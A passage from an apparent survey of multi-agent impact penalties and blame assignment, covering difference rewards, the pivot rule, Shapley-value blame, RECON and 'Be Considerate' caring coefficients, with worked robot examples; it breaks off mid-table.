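Computer scientists reached a similar rule while trying to make large teams of learning agents cooperate. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, assumed that the designer can score every combination of actions with a function *G*, which stands here for total welfare. An agent's difference reward is the actual total welfare minus what it would be if the null action replaced that agent's action:

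$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer call this and its variants the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him.

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does. If the agent switches from *aᵢ* to *a′ᵢ* while the others keep their actions, the term cancels:

$$D_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a'_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

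An agent can therefore raise its own reward only by raising total welfare by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states more generally that a designer can subtract from total welfare any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions. The pivot rule is an example, because a winner's profit is the total value of the outcome minus the value the others could have had without the winner.

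Rewarding every agent with the whole of *G* would align their interests equally well, but in a large team each agent's effect is hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which motivate employees better in small companies than in large ones. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* measured the effect with simulated players who choose a night of the week to visit a bar. A night adds little to total welfare if too few or too many players come. In one version, players rewarded with the total took 1,250 weeks to reach the best pattern, five times as long as players with a difference-style reward.

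The best pattern for the group is not necessarily good for every player. In a typical run of another version, the difference-style reward led six players to attend on each of six nights and the remaining 132 to crowd into the seventh. This was optimal for the group because it kept six nights pleasant.

### How these charges differ from an impact penalty

The pivot rule and the difference reward are both signed, so they credit an agent for benefiting others as well as penalising it for harming them. Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability give no credit for such benefits. Turner's machine with the secret cancer cure would publish the cure if it had a difference reward that counted the patients' recovery.

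Signed measures also make the choice of null action less important. A difference reward subtracts the same number from the score of every action the agent could take, so changing the null action cannot change which action is best. Wolpert and Tumer used this freedom to make learning easier. Their agents did better when the comparison replaced an agent's action with an average of all its possible actions than when it removed the agent. But with an absolute measure, the baseline determines which outcomes are not penalized, so the car on the winding road needs a sensible null action.

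An impact penalty measures change in the world or in what the agent can still do. The pivot rule measures losses to other agents, as they report them, and a difference reward measures the agent's effect on total welfare, *G*, as the designer defines it. The last two would both penalize the robot that locks a colleague in a storeroom. But neither would penalize breaking a vase that no agent reported valuing and the designer left out of *G*, which is the kind of damage impact penalties are meant to prevent.

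The rules also differ in what they assume the other agents would do if the agent were absent. Under the pivot rule, the others rearrange themselves as well as they can, while the difference reward holds their actions fixed. In the dock example, robot 2 is waiting outside. With its actions fixed, it would have kept waiting even if robot 1 had stayed away, and the dock would have stood empty, so robot 1's difference reward is the full 5. Under the pivot rule, robot 2 would have moved in, which leaves robot 1 with 2. An inaction baseline can give either result, depending on whether the simulated robot 2 repeats its actions or follows its policy.

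### A vase that either robot can break

Suppose two robots have jobs to do on either side of a shelf, and the vibration from either job would shake a vase off it. A robot gains 1 if it acts and 0 if it waits. Breaking the vase lowers total welfare by 4, whether one robot acts or both do. Total welfare is 0 if both wait, −3 if one acts and −2 if both act.

Each robot is penalized for its marginal effect. A robot that acts alone causes the whole loss and gets 1 − 4 = −3. If both act, the vase would have broken even if only one of them had acted, so neither is penalized and each gets 1.

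| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A waits | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both robots to wait, but it is also an equilibrium for both to act, which leaves total welfare at −2. The robots score higher when both act and break the vase than when both wait and spare it, so letting them communicate could worsen the outcome. If a robot cannot communicate, it does best to act when it thinks the other is more than 3/4 likely to act.

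These payoffs are the robots' difference rewards if total welfare is the sum of their task rewards minus the cost of the vase. The bad equilibrium is consistent with the proof that an agent raises total welfare when it raises its own difference reward. If robot A switched to waiting, the vase would still break, so A's reward would fall by 1 and total welfare would fall from −2 to −3. Wolpert and Tumer note that the equilibria of such a system are local maxima of total welfare. No agent can improve on them alone, but several agents changing together sometimes can.

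The corridor payoff table also consists of difference rewards, but there they overcount the harm. When both robots go, each is penalized the full 4, so the penalties add up to 8 for a harm of 4.

The pivot rule has the same gap as the difference reward. Suppose the owner of the vase reports a value of 4 for keeping it whole. If the robots honestly report 1 each for acting, the program tells them to wait, because 4 is more than 2. If each reports 5, the program lets both act, and neither pays because the other's report was enough by itself to outweigh the owner's. The same thing happens in the licence auction, with the large bidder in the owner's place. But a robot gains nothing by exaggerating alone. If robot B is honest and robot A reports 5, A pays 3 for a job worth 1.

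### Splitting the harm

To calculate the Shapley value, which Turner had tentatively suggested for dividing blame, imagine that the agents act one after another, and charge each for the harm its action adds when its turn comes. Then average each agent's charge over all the possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[H(S \cup \{i\}) - H(S)\big]$$

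*N* is the set of *n* agents that acted, and *H*(*S*) is the harm that would have occurred if only the agents in *S* had acted. The fraction is the share of orderings of the agents in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

With the vase, whichever robot acts first causes the whole loss of 4. In the corridor, the second robot does all the damage. Each robot goes first in half of the orders, so each gets a penalty of 2 in each game, and the two penalties add up to the harm. The method also works for the three robots that could otherwise overload the table without a penalty. Each gets a penalty of a third of the loss, because each is second in a third of the orders.

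This removes the bad equilibrium in the vase example, because waiting is now better whatever the other robot does. If both robots act, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, and a robot that acts alone still gets −3.

In the corridor, splitting the harm between the robots can weaken the deterrent too much. Suppose the penalty's weight is 1.5 instead of 4. Total welfare is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if both robots go and 1 if only one goes, so the second robot should wait. If it is charged for its marginal effect, it does wait, since going would give it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Under the Shapley value, it is charged only 0.75 and gains 0.25 by going, so both go. The same thing happens at any weight between 1 and 2. If it took ten robots to cause the damage, each would be charged a tenth of it, and the weight would have to exceed 10 to stop the last one.

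At a weight of 4, the Shapley value does deter the second robot, but it changes what happens when the robots choose at random. Going is worth 1 − 2*q* if the other robot goes with probability *q*, so each goes half the time instead of a quarter. This reduces blocking, with both robots waiting in 25 per cent of encounters, compared with 56 per cent under the original penalty. However, collisions rise from 6 per cent to 25, and average total welfare falls from 0.25 to 0 because the harm from the additional collisions outweighs the benefit of the additional crossings.

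A rule optimized for its worst equilibrium can do better than both of these rules. In one example from *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019), such a rule did 1.17 times better than the Shapley value and 1.45 times better than charging for marginal contributions.

The Shapley value also requires an estimate of the harm for every subset of agents. Two robots have four subsets, but the 100 copper traders have about 10³⁰, so a practical system would need a simple formula for the harm or an approximation.

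### Formal theories of blame

Computer scientists have also studied blame as a question in its own right. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from an earlier definition for a single agent, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c' - c,\, 0)}{N}$$

Here δ is how much less likely the agent thought the bad outcome would have been if it had acted differently, *c′* is the expected cost of that alternative, and *c* is the cost of what the agent did. *N* is a number here, not a set of agents, and it determines how much a high cost excuses the agent. If there are several alternatives, the formula uses the one that yields the most blame.

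This definition fails in the same way as the marginal effect. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each one's δ is close to zero and each gets almost no blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group before its members. A group is blameworthy to the extent that it could have made the outcome less likely by coordinating at a reasonable cost. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines bear a lot of blame, while fishermen with no common language bear little. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, renaming the agents changes nothing, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of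 every possible group never receives a smaller share.

An agent's share of the blame depends considerably on its beliefs. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven rejects a good bill because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that members could influence one another at some cost, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Her share of the blame is 0.073, on a scale where 1 is the most a group can bear. It rises to 0.120 if she believed that changing her vote would cost only 500. A member with the first set of beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others. A penalty based on such blame would favour an AI that overestimates the cost of behaving better. Friedenberg and Halpern allow for this by letting the beliefs that society considers reasonable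 replace the agent's own.

They also discuss the philosopher Cooper's objection that some collective blame is indivisible, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. The law sometimes avoids dividing blame. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who may then seek contributions from the rest. Each wrongdoer is liable for the whole, as in the corridor, but the victim does not collect twice.

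For agents that act many times, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure blame against the best the team could have done instead of against inaction. The two games show the same pattern under this measure. If both robots enter the corridor, they fall 3 short of the best total. Either could have made up all 3 by waiting, so the marginal method assigns 3 units of blame to each robot, 6 in total. In the vase game they fall 2 short, but neither could have improved the total alone, so the marginal method assigns no blame.

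Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can have all of the following properties:

- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the team's whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference to any group's shortfall gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, if the others keep theirs.

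The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 once, and the team earns the following:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents choose 0, the team earns nothing and falls short by 2. Either agent could have fixed this alone by choosing 2, so symmetry and efficiency require 1 unit of blame for each. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer make a difference, so invariance assigns it no blame, and efficiency assigns the whole 1.1 to agent 1. Agent 1's blame has therefore risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result.

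Designers therefore have to give something up. The four methods below all satisfy symmetry and invariance but differ in other respects. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every group an agent might join. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It takes the improvement each possible group of agents could have achieved, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over the groups.

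| Method | Blame never exceeds the shortfall | Blame covers the whole shortfall | A better policy never raises blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | no | no | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | no |
| Average participation | yes | partly | partly |

Average participation has advantages, but it assigns too little blame. In the vase example, it assigns 1/3 to each of the two robots, for a total of 2/3, when the shortfall is 2.

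Simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues showed the same trade-offs. In one, four agents could earn a reward only if enough of them changed their behaviour. The marginal method assigned too much total blame when one agent was enough, and none when at least two had to change. In another, one agent steered through a grid and a second could override it. The marginal method and average participation assigned the second agent the least blame when it had an accurate model of the first and had used it to choose its best policy. The Shapley value did not, so a penalty based on it could have given an overseer like the second agent a reason to oversee less well.

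Assigning blame also requires knowing how each agent behaves. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used estimated policies, the simplest approach typically assigned an agent too much blame. A cautious version never did, but it assigned less and less blame as the uncertainty grew. They warn that blaming agents too little encourages bad behaviour.

All these methods judge agents by results, which can conflict with ordinary rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine two drivers who collide at a junction. The first ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The second obeyed every rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding, so judging by results puts more blame on the second driver.

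*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) uses logic to distinguish active responsibility, making something happen, from passive responsibility, letting it happen. Roughly, an agent is actively responsible if its choice ensures the outcome whatever the others do, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome. When both robots act beside the shelf, each is actively responsible for the broken vase, although neither could have saved it. When both enter the corridor, each is only passively responsible for the collision, because neither ensures it but each could have prevented it.

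Agents can also use such definitions before they act. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, let each agent check whether a plan might make it responsible for a bad outcome, and proved that this can coordinate a group. In the two games, the results would depend on the kind of responsibility the robots avoid. Robots that avoid active responsibility would spare the vase but could still collide in the corridor. If they also avoid any risk of passive responsibility, both would wait at the ends of the corridor, and the blocking would return. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* instead uses each agent's calculated share of the blame as its penalty.

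## Warehouse robots that do harm only together

Two robots pushing boxes across noisy floors in adjacent rooms at the same time make a lot of noise, though one alone may disturb nobody. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated this case and let neighbouring robots choose their actions together. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead had a central program divide the blame among the robots. Their warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors, and people cannot get past when several large shelves are in one corridor at once.

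Both studies assume that the robots' tasks are independent, meaning that each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, and the team's task reward is the sum of the robots' rewards. Without side effects, each robot could plan as if it were alone. The robots in these models can't bump into each other or lock each other out, so any blocking comes from the penalty.

### The task first, side effects second

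Both studies rank the task above reducing side effects, rather than subtracting a weighted penalty from the task reward. Each robot first works out how well it can do its task, then reduces side effects only as far as a fixed allowance, called the slack, permits. Choudhury and colleagues chose a ranking because it keeps task performance close to the best possible. It also avoids measuring noise and lost time on the same scale or tuning a weight for every robot.

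The slack limits which actions a robot may consider:

$$A_2(s) = \{\,a : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \eta\,\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the task reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the total task reward the robot may give up. The robot picks the least harmful action from the list *A*₂. If it gives up η at every step, its total discounted loss is η/(1 − γ) = δ.

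Suppose δ is 20 and γ is 0.95, the discount factor in the experiments, so η is 1. At a junction, the direct route over the noisy floor is worth 60, a quiet route is worth 59.2, and waiting is worth 57. The robot is allowed to take the quiet route but not to wait. With a slack of zero, it would have to take the direct route, however much noise that made.

Ranking the task first therefore limits the kind of blocking that a heavy penalty caused in the first corridor, because the robot cannot lose more task performance than its slack allows, whatever the size of the penalty. Some harm remains whenever avoiding it would reduce performance by more than the slack, so Choudhury and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also assume that harm occurs immediately, which excludes the vase that breaks many steps after somebody puts it on a conveyor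 belt.

### Learning in groups

The robots also need an interaction graph, which links each group of robots that can cause a side effect together. If robots A, B, C and D work in a row of rooms, the graph links A to B, B to C, and C to D. The team's penalty is the sum of the penalties for the linked groups. If A, B and C all push boxes over noisy floor at once, and the penalty is 10 for each linked pair doing so, the total is 20. A link can also join three or more robots. Choudhury and colleagues supply the graph in advance.

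Each robot learns the value of its own task by itself. For each group *l*, one member keeps a shared table *Q_l* of the side effects to expect from every combination of the members' actions. After each step it updates the table:

$$Q_l(s_l, a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l, a_l) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_l + \gamma\, Q_l(s'_l, a^*_l)\,\big]$$

Here *s_l* and *a_l* are the group's state and actions, *r_l* is the penalty it has just received, *s′_l* is its next state, and α sets how fast it learns. The actions marked with a star are the ones the robots choose jointly, each from its own permitted list, to minimise the total over all groups:

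$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_l Q_l(s_l, a_l)$$

Checking every combination would take too long for a large team. Seven robots with five actions each have 78,125 combinations, but a row of seven rooms has only six neighbouring pairs, with 25 combinations each. The robots use the Max-Sum algorithm, passing messages along the links about how good each action would be for the groups involved. This finds the best combination when the graph has no loops. The experiments used only such graphs, so they do not show how well the method works when the links form loops, as they would if the rooms surrounded a courtyard.

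A small example shows what the shared table adds. Two robots must each cross a noisy strip either now or one step later, and their slack permits both. If they cross together, the penalty is 10. The shared table contains four entries:

| | B crosses now | B crosses later |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses now | 10 | 0 |
| A crosses later | 0 | 10 |

Robots that choose together can pick either of the entries with no penalty. Suppose instead that they can't communicate and each receives half the penalty. If B chooses to cross now half the time, A's expected penalty is 2.5 whichever time it picks, so A can't learn to prefer either one. The robots may still drift into crossing at different times by chance, as Reddi and Vinnicombe's two agents drifted into different roles.

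### Boxes and paint

Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with two others. In one, robots did not communicate and each received an equal share of its group's penalty. In the other, an all-knowing source gave each robot an individual penalty. Such a source would be hard to build because the harm depends on what robots do jointly. The results are averages over five random layouts.

With six box-pushing robots, the coordinated method removed about 60 per cent of the noise and the method without communication about 50 per cent. The experimenters then varied the team size and set the slack at 100 per cent. The robots mostly gave up far less task reward than this allowed, because the rule for single steps is strict. The table gives the average percentage they gave up.

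| Robots | Coordinated | No communication | Individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06 | 6.63 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 7.45 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 9.47 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 35.91 | 45.65 | 26.36 |

Coordination removed more noise than either alternative for every team size, and reduced task reward less than learning without communication did. It also spread the loss more evenly. In the team of four, one robot lost 21.6 per cent of its task reward without communication, while the others lost 3.5 per cent or less. With coordination, no robot lost more than 7.1 per cent.

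The team of seven reduced noise the most, by 90 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that their method works without using much slack, but these robots gave up more than a third of their task reward, and one gave up 45 per cent. They worked in larger rooms than the teams of five and six, so the jump in lost reward may be due more to the layout than to the number of robots.

In the second simulation, robots painted walls alongside people. Two or more robots in the same narrow corridor incurred a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person was nearby. With five robots, coordination tended to do better than learning without communication once the permitted slack exceeded 40 per cent, although the robots used less than 5 per cent.

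Choudhury and colleagues also tried to learn the penalty from people instead of having somebody specify it. A simulator shows a person a combination of robot actions, the person approves or disapproves, and a classifier extends the answers to combinations the person hasn't seen. For box-pushing, questions about randomly chosen situations worked almost as well as perfect knowledge of the harm. Questions about the robots' usual routes gave erratic results, because the classifier learned little about situations off those routes. In the painting task, both kinds of question eventually halved the side effects. These results assume that people always answer correctly.

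### Dividing the penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian wanted a method for larger teams. In a poster on the work, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems using Blame Assignment*, they object that central planning does not scale to many agents and that communication is not feasible. Their algorithm, RECON, centralises only the assessment of harm and leaves the planning to each robot. The whole procedure has four steps:

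1. Each robot finds the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor, which knows the harm function, calculates the team's penalty if all the robots follow these policies.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task first and its share of the penalty second.

To assign blame, RECON calculates how low the penalty could have been if one robot had been in a different condition and everything else had stayed the same. It uses only conditions that affect the harm. For a robot carrying a large shelf through a crowded corridor, the alternatives are a small shelf or none, because moving the robot elsewhere would not show how much the size of its load contributed.

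Let *R*(*s*) be the team's penalty in state *s*, *R*\* the highest penalty possible in any state, and *mᵢ* the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have achieved by such a change. RECON calculates a score for each robot and divides the penalty in proportion:

$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R^* + \varepsilon + R(s) - m_i\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s)$$

The constant ε is tiny (0.0001 in the experiments) and prevents division by zero.

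Suppose the penalty is 10, which is also the maximum. Robot 1 could have lowered it to 0, and robot 2 could not have lowered it at all. Leaving out ε, robot 1's score is ½(10 + 10) = 10 and robot 2's is ½(10 + 0) = 5. Robot 1 therefore receives 10/15 of the penalty, about 6.7, and robot 2 receives the remaining third, about 3.3, even though it could have done nothing to lower the penalty.

### Is the minimum share a fault?

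The minimum share comes from adding *R*\* to every score. When the penalty is at its maximum, a robot that could have made things better scores at most twice as much as one that made no difference. In a large team, it therefore receives only a small part of the penalty. If only one of 25 robots could have prevented the harm, that robot receives 0.77 of the penalty of 10, and the other 24 together receive 9.23. Milder harm also makes the shares more equal. If the penalty is 2 and the maximum is still 10, two robots like those in the example receive 1.09 and 0.91.

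This violates Triantafyllou and colleagues' invariance condition, under which an agent that makes no difference gets no blame. But RECON's shares always add up to the team's penalty, and in two of the earlier games they match the Shapley value. The table gives the penalties for robots 1 and 2 when both act and the harm is at its maximum.

| Case | Marginal effect | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
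| Corridor: either robot could prevent a harm of 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Vase on the shelf: neither could prevent a harm of 4 alone | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only robot 1 could prevent a harm of 10 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 6.7, 3.3 |

RECON thus prevents two robots from breaking the vase without a penalty. It does not need *R*\* for this, because ε alone would give the two robots equal scores. Rustagi and Saisubramanian included *R*\* to keep a robot's blame from becoming negative, which could otherwise happen when every alternative to its present condition is more harmful. It would be simpler to count the present condition among the alternatives, so that *R*(*s*) − *mᵢ* is never below zero. With that change and without *R*\*, robot 1 in the example would receive nearly the whole penalty of 10 and robot 2 almost none. The experiments did not include such a version.

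The effect of the extra blame depends on what the robot can do about it. A robot that cannot change its load may still have another route, so even an undeserved penalty can lead it out of a crowded corridor. The robots in the simulations had to complete their tasks optimally, so the penalty could only influence their choice between equally good plans. If they were allowed to perform less than optimally, the blameless robots would start making detours that worsened their performance. The minimum share doesn't change how the robots rank by blame in a given state, which helps when RECON is used to select the robots that need to plan again.

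In a second simplification, which may do more harm, RECON attaches each share to the robot's own state without recording which other robots were there. A robot with a large shelf then expects a penalty in the corridor even if it would be alone. If two robots each have a free alternative, both may stay out of the corridor when one of them could have used it. Choudhury and colleagues avoid this because their shared tables distinguish a lone robot from a pair.

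Triantafyllou and colleagues offer an alternative to RECON's formula, which divides the harm in a single state. They use the Shapley value to divide the part of an action's counterfactual effect that passes through other agents' later decisions.

### Up to a hundred simulated robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, each with five layouts. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots cooked soup near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots carried shelves through corridors.

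The first test had 25 robots and varied how many of them replanned, starting with those assigned the most blame. In the underwater and warehouse settings, the penalty fell little further once half the robots had new plans, but in the kitchen it kept falling. Updating only half the team may also help to break ties, because the robots that keep their old routes can keep using the corridor while the others avoid it.

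The robots' new plans can create harm that the monitor never assessed. If RECON penalizes two robots for meeting in one corridor, both may switch to another and meet there. Repeating the whole procedure is one option, but it takes a lot of computation and may not improve the plans each time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead trained a predictor to extend the penalties to unfamiliar situations, using features such as the size of the shelf and whether the robot is in a corridor. This generalized RECON reduced the harm more consistently than the basic version. Run times rose roughly in line with the number of robots, from 10 to 100.

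Difference rewards did no better than ignoring side effects in the kitchen and the warehouse, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian had modified the method, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. Their version compares the actual penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused by changing its condition. A robot that could have prevented all the harm therefore receives no penalty if it could also have caused just as much harm in another way.

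The simulated harm may not have been purely joint, either. In the paper's penalty function, each type of harm grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved:

$$R_N = \beta \log(\alpha N + 1)$$

*N* is the number of robots in the harmful condition, and α and β are positive constants set by the designer. The full function is the sum of such terms. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this form because an eleventh robot adds little harm when ten are already blocking a corridor. But the curve is steepest at the start, so the penalty for one robot is more than half the penalty for two. Unless the simulations left out the penalty for a lone robot, single robots caused much of the harm.

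### Two robots on a real floor

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that delivered boxes of different sizes across an indoor course. The researchers marked certain spots on the floor as harmful. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the robots were in harmful states.

| Method | Harmful states (%) |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3 |
| Modified difference reward | 38.9 |
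| Considerate method | 46.8 |
| Generalised RECON | 10.3 |

The considerate method, adapted from one that gives weight to other agents' interests, plans for one robot at a time and treats the others as part of the environment. It did 6.5 percentage points worse than making no attempt to avoid harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that such methods don't account for the interactions between agents that produce the side effects. Generalised RECON cut the rate by about three-quarters.

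This is one of the few direct measurements of how much worse robots do when they treat other robots as part of the environment, but it is a weak one. The paper does not report how many runs the trial included, so the difference of 6.5 points could be due to chance. According to the project's web page, the penalty applied when either or both robots crossed a marked spot, so the harm was not strictly joint, and a robot could have learned to avoid those spots without considering its partner.

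The adapted formula might also explain the poor result. In an earlier version of the paper, it reads

$$\alpha_1 \frac{R_1^i}{R_1^*} + \alpha_2 \frac{R_N - B_i}{R_N^*}$$

where the first term is robot *i*'s task reward and the second is the blame borne by the other robots, each divided by its maximum. If penalties are positive numbers, as they are in the blame formula, and α₂ is positive too, then a robot's reward rises when the others bear more blame. That would be the opposite of consideration. Either the sign convention changes between the formulas or the comparison was unfair to the considerate method.

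### Later work on combined effects

Later studies address parts of the problem, but none of those below tests general impact penalties on agents that do harm only together. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) present the closest successor to Choudhury's method in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that agents may break a safety constraint as a team if each handles it separately. Their simulated robots spread out to cover a set of targets without colliding, and also use Max-Sum to choose actions together.

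This method weights safety against the task instead of ranking them. Each pair of robots learns one value for the task and another for safety, then adds λ times the safety value to the task value. Suppose a bold action has a task value of 10 and a safety value of −5, and a cautious one has 9 and −1. The robots prefer the cautious action once λ exceeds 1/4. Because they learn the two values separately, an operator can change λ without retraining the robots.

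More caution did not always make the robots safer. At a λ of 5 or more, they moved erratically to escape predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones. With moderate settings, teams of three covered 70 to 82 per cent of the targets at safety levels of 93 to 99 per cent. The method also worked for ten robots, although a rival method matched its coverage at some settings, with less consistent results. The method relies on the designer to name the harm in advance. Because its graph links only pairs of robots, it would also miss a harm that takes three, which Choudhury's larger groups can represent.

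Another weakness is judging one agent's alternatives while holding the others fixed. *WONDER* (2026) examines this problem in drones that provide radio coverage. A route change that would help if one drone made it can be useless if several drones make similar changes at once. *WONDER* calls the difference between the expected and actual gain a composition gap, and reports evidence of it from 3,726 pairs of simulated drones. It proposes that the drones negotiate in rounds. In each round, one drone commits to a route, and the rest recalculate before the next one chooses. RECON's robots could use the same procedure to avoid all moving to the same empty corridor, but they would have to plan one at a time.

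In Saisubramanian's later work, the ranking of goals is no longer fixed but depends on where the robots are (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026, *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*). Near coral, underwater robots should put avoiding ecological disturbance above speed and energy, while in strong eddies they should put stability first. The robots may have to take measurements together, for example in a ring, to find out which order applies. They then share what they have learned and plan routes that avoid collisions. The experiments included five physical robots. The study does not deal with joint side effects, but its ranking would suit cases in which avoiding harm matters more than completing the task.

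### What separate agents would lack

Coordinated learning and RECON both depend on somebody who can recognise the harm. RECON's monitor gets the harm function from its design or from human feedback, and Choudhury's simulator learns it from people's approvals. The robots can discover that a penalty exists, but neither method would protect a vase that nobody thought to mention.

Both methods also need information from the whole group and require the robots to cooperate. Choudhury's robots observe their neighbours, exchange lists of permitted actions and pass messages every time they choose an action, even after training. RECON's robots can act without communicating with each other, but the monitor must first have access to all their policies and be able to impose a penalty on them.

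Agents that belong to different people may have no such arrangement. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems. It notes that users' goals may conflict and that systems that arise on their own do not always have a team lead. For instance, two companies whose robots share a loading bay would have to agree on who runs the monitor and which effects it counts.

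An impact penalty could serve as the missing harm function. The monitor would compare the actual world with one in which every robot had stayed idle. RECON could then divide the resulting penalty, since it accepts any penalty function that depends on features the robots can change. Because all the robots are idle in the baseline, a broken vase would count as a loss even if any one of them could have broken it. Neither study tried this, and the monitor would still have to choose a baseline and predict how people would behave in it.

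## Agents that weigh the interests of other agents

RECON and Choudhury's coordinated robots could reduce only harms that somebody had already described. A designer who can't list the harms may still know roughly what the other agents are trying to do. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses that knowledge by adding the other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own reward. The designer decides how much the others' gains and losses count, whereas the pivot rule charges an agent the full loss it causes them.

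### Caring coefficients

In the basic version, the agent acts alone until it has finished, and the others act afterwards. A value function *V* gives the total reward that another agent can expect from a given state onwards. The acting agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it works with several possible value functions and a probability *P*(*V*) for each. On the step that ends its task in state *s′*, it receives

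$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

and on every earlier step only α₁*r*₁. Here *r*₁ is its task reward and γ the discount factor. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1, an α₂ of 0 makes the agent ignore everyone else, and an α₂ of 1 makes it count their rewards like its own.

Without discounting, the basic future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues is a special case of this formula where every value function is the agent's own. Using other agents' value functions makes a difference when their abilities differ from the agent's. In the conference version of the work, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), a robot cooks in a shared kitchen before someone else does. The table gives the extra steps the robot takes, followed by the extra steps the next cook needs.

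| Consideration for | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, 0 |
| the robot's own later tasks | 1, 0 | 1, fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| the next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the robot only has to close the fridge, and considering either its own later tasks or the next cook's is enough to make it do so. After cooking with peanuts, a robot that considers only its own later tasks wipes the kitchen, which takes one step. The next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. The robot is also tall, so if it plans only for itself, it may put the salt on a shelf that takes the next cook longer to reach. In the last test, the robot turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

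The formula averages over the others, so a large gain for one can outweigh a loss for another. Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives to the sum. The worst-case version looks only at the value function that gives the lowest result:

$$\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

The losses-only version gives no credit for improving on the starting state *s*₀:

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

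In a constructed example, a robot can leave a key in three places, and two people are equally likely to need it next. Each person's score is minus the number of steps they would have to take.

| Where the robot leaves the key | Ann | Ben | Average | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
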